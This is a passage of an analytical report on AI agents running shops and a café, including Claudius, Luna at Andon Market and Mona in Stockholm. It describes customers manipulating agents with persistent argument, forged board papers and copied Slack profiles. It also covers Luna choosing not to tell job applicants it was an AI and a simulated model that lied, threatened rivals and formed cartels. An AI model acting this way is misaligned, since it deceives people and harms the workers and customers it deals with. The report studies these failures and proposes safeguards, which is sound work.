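These events suggest that the second setup was somewhat harder to exploit. When Claudius ran the shop alone, persistent argument was enough to make the goods free. With Seymour in place, the promotion stopped, and a reporter had to forge board papers to bring it back. But the journalists had learned from the first round, and each setup ran only once. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's red team, called the result "enormous progress". That may be fair compared with what earlier models could do, although the shop still gave away nearly all of its stock.

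The Decoder suggests that long chat histories may have overloaded Claudius's context window, causing it to lose track of its rules. This fits Long's 140 messages fairly well, but it explains the forged documents less well. Those would have been a problem even for an agent with a perfect memory, because neither Claudius nor Seymour could reliably check whether the board had met, whereas a human shop manager could have phoned someone.

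Anthropic's own shops made steady weekly profits during the same period, so the newsroom result suggests that those profits depended a good deal on customers who had stopped trying to exploit the agent. An operator who reports that an agent made money should also report how hard its customers tried to exploit it, or at least who they were.

### Visitors to the AI Village

While the AI Village's chat was open, visitors could post suggestions where the agents coordinated their work. They didn't have to pay or explain why they were there, and some used the chat to mislead the agents.

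In June and July 2025, while the agents were competing to make the most profit from online merchandise stores, they fell for "elaborate troll campaigns about surging squirrel stocks", according to AI Digest's timeline. A week earlier, during a break between goals, they had narrowly avoided a jailbreak by a user promoting an obscure productivity framework. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote these summaries, and AI Digest warns that they may contain mistakes. They don't include how many hours or sales the agents lost to the squirrel stories.

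Visitors to the Village probably hurt the agents less than other problems did. Claude Opus 4 won the competition with a profit of $126, and Gemini never managed to list a product because of technical problems. Visitors could waste the agents' time, but they had less to gain than customers in the shops because the Village had no fridge of goods.

AI Digest closed the chat in August, which removed the easiest way for both trolls and helpful visitors to reach the agents. The agents did not become noticeably more focused. In the last week of that month, they spent most of their time documenting "platform bugs" that were probably their own mistakes. In early September they abandoned a debate tournament to document more bugs, although staff repeatedly told them to return to it. They found that they could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they had reported.

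This before-and-after comparison is imperfect because three new models joined on 18 August and the goals kept changing, but it suggests that visitors were only one source of distraction.

### Which remedies worked

The remedies that worked best were steps that a customer could not get around just by being charming. Claudius had to look up the cost before quoting a price, and it could ask for payment before placing an order.

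Both steps protect the shop only while the agent intends to charge a sensible price. A payment link collects nothing if a customer has convinced the agent that charging is against company policy, and in the Happy Hour case Ben paid with credit that the agent had given him. As Claudius got better at pricing, people who wanted free goods had more reason to argue about who was in charge and what the rules were. The forged board papers were part of such an argument, and research into wholesale prices would not have exposed them.

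Checking identity partly solves this problem. Andon's software originally gave its agents only the name of each Slack user, so some customers copied an Andon employee's profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. An agent that sees only names cannot tell apart two people with the same name, however sceptical it is. The operator has to give the agent an account identifier that users can't copy and decide in advance which accounts may change its instructions.

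No one got a cheap MacBook, because Andon still required a person to complete every purchase. Human review also stopped an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A customer pretending to have a budget of $1 million had asked the agent to obtain new language-processing algorithms, and the agent had drafted the email to open licensing talks on behalf of a vending machine business. Human review is effective, but it hides how the agent would have done without it. If a reviewer blocks the ten worst orders, the agent's judgment will look better in the accounts than it was.

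Andon found that an agent also often corrected course when Andon's staff or a well-meaning customer reminded it of its profit goal and asked whether a plan was feasible. This happened with the end of the Happy Hour and with the onion deal, where the reminder concerned the Onion Futures Act. These corrections depended on someone who happened to be reading the channel and knew enough to object. A scaffold could send reminders on a schedule, but it would have difficulty anticipating which obscure law a plan might break.

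Adding an AI manager was the least successful remedy, at least with the models of 2025. Anthropic later reduced unwise discounts by improving the prompts, which cost less than running a second agent.

Newer models may need less of this protection, and Andon's simulated vending tests, reported in *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* (Novak, 2026), suggest why. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.6 after Anthropic removed training on business skills and on withstanding adversarial agents. Claude Opus 5 then made more money than any other model Andon had tested, and scammers could not trick it into giving them money. It also lied, threatened rivals, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds.

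These results come from a simulation, and no one has published a comparable test of Opus 5 on a room full of journalists. The results do show that a model can be firm without being fair. Seymour Cash approved refunds too easily, but a model that never gives way may keep money it owes. An operator who chooses a model for its resistance to scammers should therefore also test it with customers who have a legitimate complaint.

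## Hiring employees and contractors

Claudius had no authority to employ anyone when it offered an Anthropic employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge. In April 2026, Andon Labs gave most of that authority to Luna, the agent in charge of Andon Market. With its $100,000 and company card, Luna had to find people to fit out an empty shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and then people to work in it. Claudius's restockers already worked for Andon, but Luna had to recruit strangers through job sites and business listings.

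### What Andon did itself

Andon announced the shop in a blog post that PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* dates to 9 April. In the post, quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, the company said it had let Luna "do whatever it wanted with" the shop. Luna had a phone number, email, internet access and a view of the shop through security cameras. Unlike Claudius, it could therefore phone strangers and look at the shelves.

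Besides signing the lease, Andon helped with permits and other legal matters, which Luna "sometimes struggled with", Petersson told Business Insider, as SFist (2026) reports. The rent was $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). That comes to $270,000 over three years, and Luna's entire budget would have covered about 13 months of it. The landlord relied on Andon to pay the rent and so did not have to decide whether to trust Luna.

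Sources differ on how closely Andon supervised Luna's spending. According to Fortune (2026), Petersson describes the company's AI-run businesses as having no human "decision-makers", but Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’* reports that Andon approves significant purchases. Luna's own statements support both accounts. In *On Running a Real Business*, written 13 days into the venture, it listed decisions that needed no approval. In an interview for Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, it named the Andon employees who approve some of the others. Luna probably made the routine decisions, with Andon able to veto the expensive ones. If so, a list of what Andon vetoed would be better evidence of Luna's judgement than the finished shop is.

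| Step | Luna's part | Andon's part |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | None | Signed it |
| Permits and legal matters | Attempted some | Helped where Luna struggled |
| Products, prices and decor | Decided them | Approved significant purchases |
| Job advertisements | Wrote and posted them | Lent its company papers |
| Interviews | Held them and chose whom to hire | No reported part |
| Employment | Gives the daily orders | Is the employer and pays the wages |
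| Building work | Found and instructed the contractors | Supplied the card and the money |

### From job advertisement to offer

Ryan's *Will AI Store Managers Be Better Than Human Ones?*, drawing on Andon's blog, reports that within five minutes of starting, Luna had made profiles on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist, written a job description and published the listings. Luna also uploaded the articles of incorporation, the document that legally creates a company, so that the sites could verify the business. A human manager might have taken an afternoon to do this, but the time saved matters little for a shop with a three-year lease. The articles probably mattered more than the speed, because an agent without a company would have had no such document to upload.

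Luna then screened the applicants and quickly declined those with no retail experience. These included computer science and physics students who had said the AI project interested them, a few of whom Ryan considers promising. The rule is defensible for a tiny shop whose manager can't train newcomers in person. But it also excluded the applicants who best understood what they would be joining, which Luna probably didn't intend, and favoured people who may have thought they were applying to an ordinary gift shop.

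Hiring staff who come for the wages rather than to see the AI is partly an advantage for anyone trying to learn from the experiment. They are more like typical shop workers, and they are less likely to forgive a bad manager just because the situation is interesting.

The interviews took between five and 15 minutes, and Luna did most of the talking. Andon's founders said that AIs are "absolutely terrible at being concise". Accounts differ on whether the calls took place on Google Meet, on Zoom or by phone, but according to Moneywise Luna kept its camera off, so applicants would have heard only a voice. An interviewer who talks for most of a ten-minute call learns very little about the applicant, so Luna may by then have been relying mainly on the written application and using the interview mostly to sell the job.

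Luna offered jobs to about half of the people it interviewed. Early reports count two hires, while SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026), drawing on Heather Knight's reporting for the New York Times, counts three. The counts probably differ because some reports include only full-time staff. An employee told Pirate Wires (2026) in August that he had worked there part-time from the start and was one of three people Luna had hired.

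By these numbers, Luna would have interviewed only about four to six people if everyone who received an offer had accepted it. If it interviewed many more, most of the people it chose must have turned the job down or dropped out, and they are missing from the coverage. Their reasons would be better evidence about how workers respond to an AI boss than the two or three acceptances, which come from the people who minded least.

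The offers also differed in pay. The two women earn $2 an hour less than Felix Johnson, the one man, which Luna attributed to his greater retail experience. On full-time hours the difference would come to about $4,000 a year. California's Equal Pay Act allows an employer to pay a man more than a woman for similar work if he has more experience, but the employer has to show that experience accounts for the whole difference. Luna's explanation to a reporter is weak evidence of that, because a language model can give a plausible reason for a figure whether or not the reason played any part in setting it. What Luna wrote at the time of the offers would be much better evidence.

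Three employees are also far too few to show whether sex influenced the pay. An operator could test for this before hiring anyone by giving the agent many invented applications that differ only in the applicants' names and comparing the wages it proposes.

### What applicants learned about Luna

Someone applying to Andon Market could complete the 15-minute interview without knowing that the interviewer was an AI, or that the same AI would be their manager if hired, which would affect every shift they worked.

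Luna had thought about this. It said that AI management was not something it would "lead with in a job listing", because "it would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants" before they had read about the role. What it then did in the interviews is less certain:

| Account | Basis | What Luna told applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Leib | Andon's website | That it was an AI, if they asked directly; it did not always begin by saying so |
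| SFist | Business Insider's reporting | Nothing at the outset, to the two people it hired, about an AI being their only boss |
| Ryan | Andon's blog and press reports | Nothing about being an AI, unless they asked |
| Felix Johnson | His interview with NBC Bay Area | That he would not speak to a human during the hiring process, when he asked |

The accounts are consistent with Luna answering truthfully when applicants asked, but they differ on whether it ever volunteered the information. Andon's "not always" allows for some interviews in which Luna did, while Ryan writes that it "refused". Andon says it monitors every interaction, so it should have the best record, but it also has the most reason to choose mild wording. It could settle the matter by publishing the number of interviews in which Luna raised the subject first.

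SFist describes Luna's failure to say it was an AI as neglect, but Luna's own explanation suggests the omission was deliberate, at least in the advertisement. A reminder in the prompt is enough for an agent that forgets to disclose that it is an AI, but an agent that chose more applicants over honesty needs an instruction forbidding that trade-off.

Luna's reason has some merit. A reader who sees "your manager will be an AI" in the first line may take it for a joke or a scam and stop before learning that a real company pays the wages. But this reason only supports putting the fact later in the advertisement, and it no longer applies once an applicant has read about the role and joined a call. If the fact would deter good applicants, it matters to them, and that is usually a good reason to tell them before they leave another job.

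Telling applicants about the AI only when they ask protects only those who are already suspicious. Many human interviewers leave their cameras off, so a missing video feed would not make most applicants suspect an AI. Andon's Stockholm café disclosed the AI's role in the first line of its job advertisement and still found baristas. An advertisement could also reassure applicants by explaining that an AI runs the shop from day to day but Andon Labs employs and pays the staff.

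Johnson is the only applicant whose reaction is known in any detail. He answered the advertisement on Indeed, asked about speaking to a human, was told he would not, and took the job anyway. Moneywise describes him as wary. His case shows that the discovery need not put off an experienced shop worker, but he was employed by the company that runs the experiment when he spoke to reporters, and reporters visiting the shop were unlikely to meet applicants who had been put off.

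### Painters, furniture and a mural

Luna needed contractors before it needed shop staff. It found painters on the review site Yelp, sent an enquiry, gave them instructions over the phone and paid them when they had finished. *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* (Pena, 2026) reports that they were painting Luna's own design. Another contractor built the furniture and put up the shelving, and a muralist painted the shop's logo on the back wall. Luna had trouble reproducing the logo, a simple smiley face, the same way each time, which is a problem when someone else has to copy it onto a wall. An operator could avoid this by saving one approved image and having the agent send only that.

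The painters are better evidence than the employees that an agent can get strangers to do physical work. They had no continuing job to protect, and they could have ignored the enquiry, named a high price or walked out. Luna paid on completion, so they also risked not being paid. Presumably they accepted because the job looked like any other, with a caller who knew how the walls should look and a business that had a street address and a payment card, both supplied by Andon.

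A painting job also suits an agent unusually well because the agent can give the instructions in a phone call, the painters bring their own skill and equipment, and anyone can judge the result by looking at the wall. With cameras in place, Luna could in principle inspect the work before paying, whereas Claudius had to rely on a restocker's report of what was on the shelf.

In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna mentioned other vendors who "ghost" it, meaning that they stop replying. People who run small shops make the same complaint, so the silence isn't evidence that vendors were avoiding an AI. Testing for that would require sending matched enquiries, half from the AI and half from a human manager, and comparing the number of replies.

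Luna also made mistakes that a person on the premises would have been less likely to make. For example, it booked an early-morning internet installation without checking that anyone could be at the shop to let the installer in. It had apparently not considered that people, unlike the agent, need keys and are not available at all hours.

The best-known mistake was an attempt to hire a painter in Afghanistan. Ryan notes that NBC News reported it, and OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributes it to a system error. Afghanistan comes first in most alphabetical lists of countries, so the agent may have failed to change the default on a web form. That would make it the same kind of error as a wrong click in the AI Village, except that a stranger might have answered the advertisement.

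The OECD's monitor classes the shop as an incident, meaning that harm has occurred, rather than a hazard, meaning that it could. But the entry lists only potential harm for the Afghan job, and the classification is based mainly on Luna's false statements and its surveillance of staff. A scaffold could prevent most errors of this type by showing the agent a job's location, date and price in plain text and requiring it to confirm them before the listing goes out. Luna knew where its shop was, so the safeguard could be this simple.

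### Why Andon is the legal employer

Because Luna cannot be party to a contract, Andon employs the staff, and it promised them "guaranteed pay, fair wages, and full legal protections".

Andon would therefore still owe the wages if Luna spent its whole budget. An employee could bring a complaint about unpaid hours or discrimination against the company. Andon would also have to defend the $2 pay gap, even if Luna chose the figures.

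Andon promised that no one's livelihood would depend on "an AI's judgment alone", but employees can still lose their jobs. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Luna decided in August to dismiss one of them. In keeping with the promise, people at Andon reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

Andon followed that promise with the words "For now". It expects that people will eventually be unable to stay in the loop, and that such guarantees will then become "intractable". This treats human review and guaranteed wages as one protection, though they require very different resources. Reviewing an agent's decisions takes human time, which grows with the number of agents and decisions. Guaranteeing wages takes a contract and a solvent company, and a payroll department can pay ten thousand people without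 examining any of their manager's orders. Even if human review became impractical, a government could still require every worker under an AI manager to have a legal employer who owes the wages.

The same arrangement limits what the hiring shows. The job sites verified Andon's papers, the landlord signed with Andon, and applicants weighed an offer of ordinary shop work with a guaranteed wage. Their acceptance is good evidence that people in San Francisco will take a retail job, weaker evidence that they will work for an AI, and weaker still that an AI could recruit a workforce without a company's name and money. Luna was responsible for how it wrote the advertisement, whom it rejected, how it ran the interviews and whom it chose.

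Andon could not ethically have withdrawn the protection to make the test purer, because it would have been recruiting people into jobs with nobody responsible for paying them. A better approach is to keep the company and the job the same and change only who does the recruiting. No one has done this with a shop, but economists have done it with job interviews.

### Controlled experiments on AI interviewers

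For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel worked with a recruitment firm filling customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. In every group, human recruiters decided whom to hire based on the interview and a standardised test. Because assignment was random, differences in outcomes between the first two groups can be attributed to the interviewer.

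Applicants assigned to the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer, 18% more likely to start the job, and 17% more likely to start and still be there after 30 days. These are relative increases across all applicants, including those who never got an offer. The last two increases are nearly equal, so the extra recruits seem to have stayed at about the same rate as the other recruits. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

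The transcripts suggest that this is because the AI's interviews drew out more information relevant to the hiring decision than the human ones did. Luna did nearly the opposite in its short calls, where it did most of the talking. The voice agent had a structured interview to conduct and no shop to promote, while Luna was working from a broad instruction to open a business. An operator who wants better interviews could therefore start by giving the agent a fixed list of questions and a limit on how long it may speak.

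The experiment also bears on Luna's fear of putting people off. Among applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. About 5% of those assigned to it ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, which is a small loss for most employers. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI, so the strongest candidates may be the most wary of it. Applicants were also agreeing only to a single interview with an AI, after which humans would assess them and manage those who were hired, so people who accepted the interview might still refuse to work under an AI manager.

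The result also does not cover Luna's decision to hire. Jabarian and Henkel tested an AI that gathered information for human judges, whereas Luna also judged the information and made the offer itself. A poor interview does less damage when a recruiter can rely on a test score instead, and the recruiters in the Philippines gave the test more weight when an AI had conducted the interview.

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, study a different form of automation, the asynchronous interview, in which applicants record answers to set questions with no interviewer present. They randomised more than 3,000 applicants between asynchronous and live online interviews, and they also study the use of AI to assess the answers. Separating the interview from the assessment helps in interpreting Luna's case, where one agent did both and either step could have led to a bad hire.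 An operator could apply this separation on a small scale by having a person assess the same recorded interviews without seeing the agent's choices, then comparing the two shortlists.

In both experiments, employers hired people through an established recruitment process. RentAHuman, an online marketplace that opened in February 2026, drops most of that structure. Agents can search it for people and post paid tasks, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a building, and the person who accepts has a customer rather than an employer. The size of such a site is easy to overstate, because signing up is free and a person can write a task and post it through an agent. Registrations measure only interest in the work, so a better measure is the number of tasks that an agent decided needed doing and that someone completed and was paid for.

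## Scheduling, supervising and dismissing shop staff

After hiring staff, Luna had to make sure that one of them was in the shop whenever it was open. Andon Market's website lists opening hours on all seven days, for a total of 56 hours a week, which is more than one full-time employee would normally work. Luna therefore needed a rota, but it still didn't have one on the shop's second day.

### The missing rota

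The Next Web reports that Luna lost the rota the day after the shop opened, then emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. Moneywise says instead that Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the second day. A calendar kept outside the agent's memory would protect a rota from being lost, but it wouldn't help if Luna had never scheduled anyone. A simple program that checks for opening hours with no one assigned would catch either problem.

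Both reports say the failure happened on the shop's second day, so that version is the best supported. The calendar date is less certain. Other accounts refer to the opening weekend, but Pirate Wires reports that the shop opened on Wednesday, 1 April, which would make its second day a Thursday.

Luna had only about three employees and emailed them all at once. This was quick, but each could assume that another would go. A human manager would probably have phoned the person most likely to be free, and Luna could have done the same. Petersson called the timing ironic, because that was the day the shop most needed to be ready.

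In a separate mix-up, Luna arranged for a technician and a member of Andon's staff to be at the shop early on a Sunday, when the staff member was not due to work. This was probably for the internet installation that Luna had booked without checking who could open the door. In both cases Luna made plans for the shop without confirming that a particular person had agreed to be there.

### A day on the shop floor

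In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day about prices, stock, suppliers, the website, social media and staff schedules, most of them without human input. In one week it approved orders of tinned seafood and greeting cards, arranged to sell art on consignment and changed employees' shifts. It asked what it called "the Board" when a tool was broken or missing, or when it was unsure about strategy.

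The employees did the physical work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that in the shop's first month, Felix Johnson, the store lead, and his colleagues greeted customers and restocked shelves. "We're not pushing sales," Johnson said. "We're just kind of seeing what goes right, what goes wrong." His view of the job differed from the instructions given to his manager, Luna, which were to make a profit. He may have been right about what Andon wanted, since the company says it never expected a profit.

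The fullest description of Luna as a supervisor comes from an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes at length. Luna tracked deliveries and wrote to vendors, while a clerk named Carson and his co-workers handled the goods. Slashdot takes Carson to be the clerk whom other reporters call Felix. Luna also looked at photos of the shop floor and sent instructions based on them. It repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked Carson to remove it.

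Carson sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. He said it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that had a checklist. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when employees needed time off.

Carson's refusals probably helped the shop, because he could see whether customers were present, while Luna had only photos and his messages. But if staff ignore the worst instructions without saying so, the shop will look better managed than it is. An operator could find out how often this happens by asking employees to mark each instruction as done, refused or pointless.

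Luna handled sales itself. Nothing had a price tag, and SFist reports that employees apparently weren't told the prices either. Customers had to pick up a telephone, tell Luna what they wanted and pay at an iPad. When a reporter from the news site SFGate tried to buy an Olipop soda from Felix in September, Felix sent him to the telephone. Luna replied that the shop did not sell lollipops, then corrected itself and took the payment. The reporter noted that buying the drink from Felix would have been faster.

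This arrangement gave Luna a record of every sale and something to do in the shop, but the shop couldn't trade without Luna. In June, two visitors from the psychiatry division of a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee on duty wasn't authorised to take cash or a card. The Next Web describes about two weeks of emails, failed payment links and contradictory instructions before the mugs arrived broken. A price list and permission to take cash would have let the employee complete the sale in a minute.

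Employees' opinions of the job varied, even in a staff of three. One told Pirate Wires in August that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and that his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". He was mainly worried that Luna wasn't making money. But Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that workers found having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting". The satisfied employee still worked there when he spoke, which may have made him kinder, although someone afraid for his job would be unlikely to call his boss a non-entity.

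### Supervision by camera

Luna could also watch the staff through the shop's security cameras. It once saw an employee using a phone and responded by tightening the rules in the employee handbook, which it had written.

Many human managers would dislike seeing an employee on a phone, but most would first ask what the person was doing. Luna can be reached only by message or telephone, so the employee might have been answering it. A still image can't show whether that was the case, and Luna's trouble with the electrical cover is a reason not to base discipline on its reading of images. An operator could require the agent to ask the employee for an explanation before it changes a rule or records a complaint.

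Luna was much slower to deal with lateness than with phone use, although lateness cost the shop more. A single picture can show phone use, but to notice that somebody is often late, a manager has to compare each arrival with the rota and keep count over several weeks. Luna had the cameras, but apparently nothing in its scaffold kept that count.

### The dismissal of August 2026

On 14 August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire an employee, the first time to its knowledge that an AI boss had done so. The news spread through coverage such as *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), a TIME exclusive. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts (74%). Some summaries wrongly describe these late arrivals as no-shows. Andon did not name the employee, and a version of the story about a "Darnell Okafor" is satire.

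People at Andon had a larger part in the decision than the headlines suggest. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* gives the order of the prompts, and other reports fill in the steps around them:

| Stage | What Luna did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | Wrote an attendance policy in the handbook | No reported part |
| The late arrivals | Lost track of the policy; gave warnings and arranged extra training | The employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts |
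| The first prompt | Went back to the handbook | Andon asked it to search its memory and consider whether the employee was the right fit |
| The first recommendation | Proposed a formal warning | Andon told it about earlier warnings and prompted it further |
| The second recommendation | Proposed dismissal, and said a conversation would be the best way to do it | Andon reviewed the proposal |
| The dismissal | Worked through the steps for ending the job and telling the other staff | Andon carried it out |
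| The replacement | Quickly recommended a new candidate | Andon judged the choice hasty |

According to The Star, the policy said that three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and that repeated lateness could lead to termination. The employee was on time for only six shifts, so the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift. If those nine shifts fell within 30 days, Luna should have issued the written warning with at least 14 shifts left.

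Instead, the AI manager routinely forgave the employee. This makes the policy harder to apply than the total suggests, because it counted only *unexcused* lateness and its reported terms don't specify whether a manager's forgiveness was an excuse. An employee whose manager keeps accepting apologies could reasonably conclude that the rule no longer applied. But The Next Web reports months of progressively stronger warnings, so the employee must have had some notice before the dismissal.

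*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026), citing Andon's own post, reports that the employee's late arrivals left the shop closed for hours. There were other complaints. The employee once asked to buy snacks with the company card, and Luna agreed and then changed its mind, but the employee went anyway. Another time, the employee announced a second trip to the store, and Luna replied "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

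Luna couldn't enforce either message. It could see an empty shop on camera and object, but it couldn't stand at the counter or stop someone at the door. Carson also ignored instructions, but he did so to stay with the customers. When employees can ignore a manager this easily, the manager's main remaining power is to dismiss them, and Luna needed Andon for that.

### Who made the decision

Luna wrote the policy, judged the employee's record against it and recommended dismissal. Andon's staff noticed that a decision was needed, told Luna where to look, supplied a missing fact and asked again after Luna's first answer. If they had accepted that answer, the employee would have received a formal warning and kept the job, at least for a while.

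That first answer was arguably correct given the information Luna had. Its policy called for a written warning first, and it apparently no longer remembered the warnings it had already given. The change of mind may therefore have been a sensible response to new information, and not simply giving in to pressure.

But Andon's wording makes this hard to tell. Andon asked Luna to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit", which most people would take as a hint. Claudius had given in to almost any customer who pressed it, and Luna may share that tendency. The person asking was also from the company that owned the shop. Andon could have reduced the problem by asking Luna to list any staffing matters that needed attention, without mentioning the employee.

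Andon replayed the scenario with other models. The most advanced ones reached the same verdict as Luna, and weaker ones hesitated more. This is decent evidence that the verdict was not specific to one model. It is weaker evidence about whether those models would have raised the matter themselves, and how much weaker depends on whether the replay began before or after Andon's prompt. A more informative test would run the same weeks of messages three times, once with no prompt, once with a neutral request to review the staff, and once with a question about how to help the employee stay.

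Reports differ on which model made the decision. The Star names Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web names Sonnet 4.6, the model Luna used when the shop opened. The Next Web may have repeated the earlier description. The difference would matter when comparing this decision with Andon's replays, which compared stronger and weaker models.

Andon's review was the last safeguard before the employee lost the job. Petersson said the company would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical, and he did not think it was. A reviewer applying that test would approve many dismissals he would not have chosen himself. The reviewers also came from the same small company whose staff had prompted Luna to reconsider the employee. An independent reviewer who saw the attendance record and the employee's explanation, but not Luna's recommendation, would have been a stronger check.

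Petersson thinks a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier". He is probably right, given that the shop was closed for hours at a time. A human manager would also have been more likely to confront the employee after the third or fourth late arrival, when the job might still have been saved. Because Luna acted slowly, the employee was paid for more weeks but had less chance to correct the problem under a clear rule.

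Luna was much faster at filling the vacancy. It had just recommended dismissing someone for being unreliable, and Andon described it as a bit "quick" to recommend a replacement who was possibly under-qualified and had missed the first interview appointment.

### Why Luna did not act sooner

The way Luna receives information explains much of its seemingly kind patience with late employees. When an employee is late, the newest message in Luna's prompt might be an apology, which Luna can handle with a friendly reply. By the next apology, perhaps days later, the first has left the context window. Luna can therefore respond reasonably to each apology without noticing that there have been 17.

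*AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) treats the case as an example of agents' difficulty in acting without direct prompts. People have this difficulty too, but a human manager who opens the shop to waiting customers for the fifth time gets annoyed and remains annoyed from one week to the next, whereas Luna had only its notes to carry over.

The handbook had the same weakness. According to Andon, it "disappeared" from Luna's memory. Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026) specifies that this was Luna's working memory, which probably means the context window. Luna could apparently consult the handbook once someone told it to make a "deep memory search", so the text had probably survived in storage. Until then, nothing in Luna's working memory mentioned the handbook, so Luna had no reason to search for it and the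 rules had no effect.

Better judgement would not have helped Luna much until something showed it the policy and the attendance record together. Once that happened, even a hesitant model had the facts it needed. The problem was different in the office shops, where customers talked Claudius out of rules it could already see, and better judgement might have helped.

Operators can fix much of this with ordinary software. An electronic time clock could record arrivals, compare them with the rota and alert the agent on the third late arrival, attaching the relevant paragraph of the handbook. Operators could also keep a short list of the handbook's main rules permanently in the agent's instructions. Both are easy to set up because the operator knows in advance which rule applies and what to count.

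They would not cover problems that nobody thought to count. To find those, the operator could schedule a weekly review in which the agent reads the past week's messages and lists anything that happened more than twice. Such a review might have identified the snack runs as well as the lateness. It would also show whether an agent can find a staffing problem by itself, as long as the operator's standing prompt doesn't name the problem.

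These gaps became more important in September 2026, when Andon announced Pion, a version of its platform that lets other people hand a business over to agents. Pion began as a research preview with a waiting list. At Andon Market, a researcher whose job was to study the agent noticed the late employee. An ordinary business owner who uses such a system to avoid managing staff may not read the messages at all.

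### The shop's money

In the month the shop opened, Luna had already spent about $13,000 of its $100,000, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. Ynetnews's report on the August dismissal puts the balance at $61,200. The balance was $60,000 when SFGate's reporter visited in September. Monitors in the shop showed its sales to the dollar, and the reporter wrote that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model.

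The shop probably lost more than the $40,000 fall in its balance. At $7,500 a month, rent from April to mid-September would have come to about $41,000, slightly more than the whole fall. That would have left nothing for wages, building work, stock or the AI model, and sales did not cover even the cost of the model. The balance also fell by only about $1,200 between the August and September reports, far less than one month's rent. Andon therefore seems to have been paying some of the large bills from another account.

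Keeping one person in the shop for 56 hours a week at, say, $20 an hour would cost about $4,900 a month in wages before payroll taxes. Rent would bring the total to more than $12,000 a month, which Luna could do little to reduce because Andon had signed the lease and someone had to be present. A fair account of Luna's performance would list these costs separately from the ones it controlled, such as stock, and include both in the profit or loss.

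Covering those costs required a lot of sales for such a quiet shop. Rent alone comes to about $31 per opening hour. The shop's logo mugs sell for $28, so selling one an hour would not cover the rent even if Luna got them for free. When Carson spoke to IEEE Spectrum about an hour into his shift, two customers had come in. Both took free pins and stickers, but neither bought anything. SFGate's reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers, though he thought the location was good for passing trade.

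Luna's choice of stock gave people few reasons to come back. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times report from April, describes empty front windows, no sign outside, two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. In September SFGate found a version of Connect Four, possibly the same one, along with random paperbacks, soap dispensers and a small choice of snacks. Luna may have reordered the game because it sold well. If not, Luna had tracked what customers bought for five months and changed little in response.

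Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, which could have supplied the shop for years. It put 999 of them on sale, which at least gave it a chance to recover some money. An employee who opened the delivery could have told Luna immediately that the order was a mistake, and requiring staff to approve large quantities would have prevented it.

Luna was still running the shop late in the year. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), published on 2 December, includes a photograph of the checkout screen showing the name of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), gives that model's release date as 9 November, so the photograph was taken at most a few weeks before the article was published.

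The screen also shows $26,247.21 with no label. If this is the remaining balance, the shop had used up nearly $34,000 in under three months, after spending only about $1,200 between the August and September reports. Stocking up for Christmas, a more expensive model or a change in which bills Luna paid could each explain part of the increase. But the number could equally be the shop's total sales since April, or roughly $3,300 a month, less than half the rent.

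## Ordering supplies and obtaining permits: the Stockholm café

Andon Labs opened its Stockholm café, managed by Mona, seventeen days after Luna's shop opened. Business Today's *Meet Mona the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026) gives the date as 18 April 2026. Selling food made the manager's job harder because bread, unlike candles, doesn't keep, so it has to arrive on the right morning in roughly the right amount. The café also needed a permit for outdoor tables on a street Mona had never seen.

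Mona reportedly ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro at first (Qahwa World, *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*). Its instructions were short. Hanna Petersson of Andon's technical staff said that Mona had to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and try to work out the operational details by itself (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

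### Setting up the café

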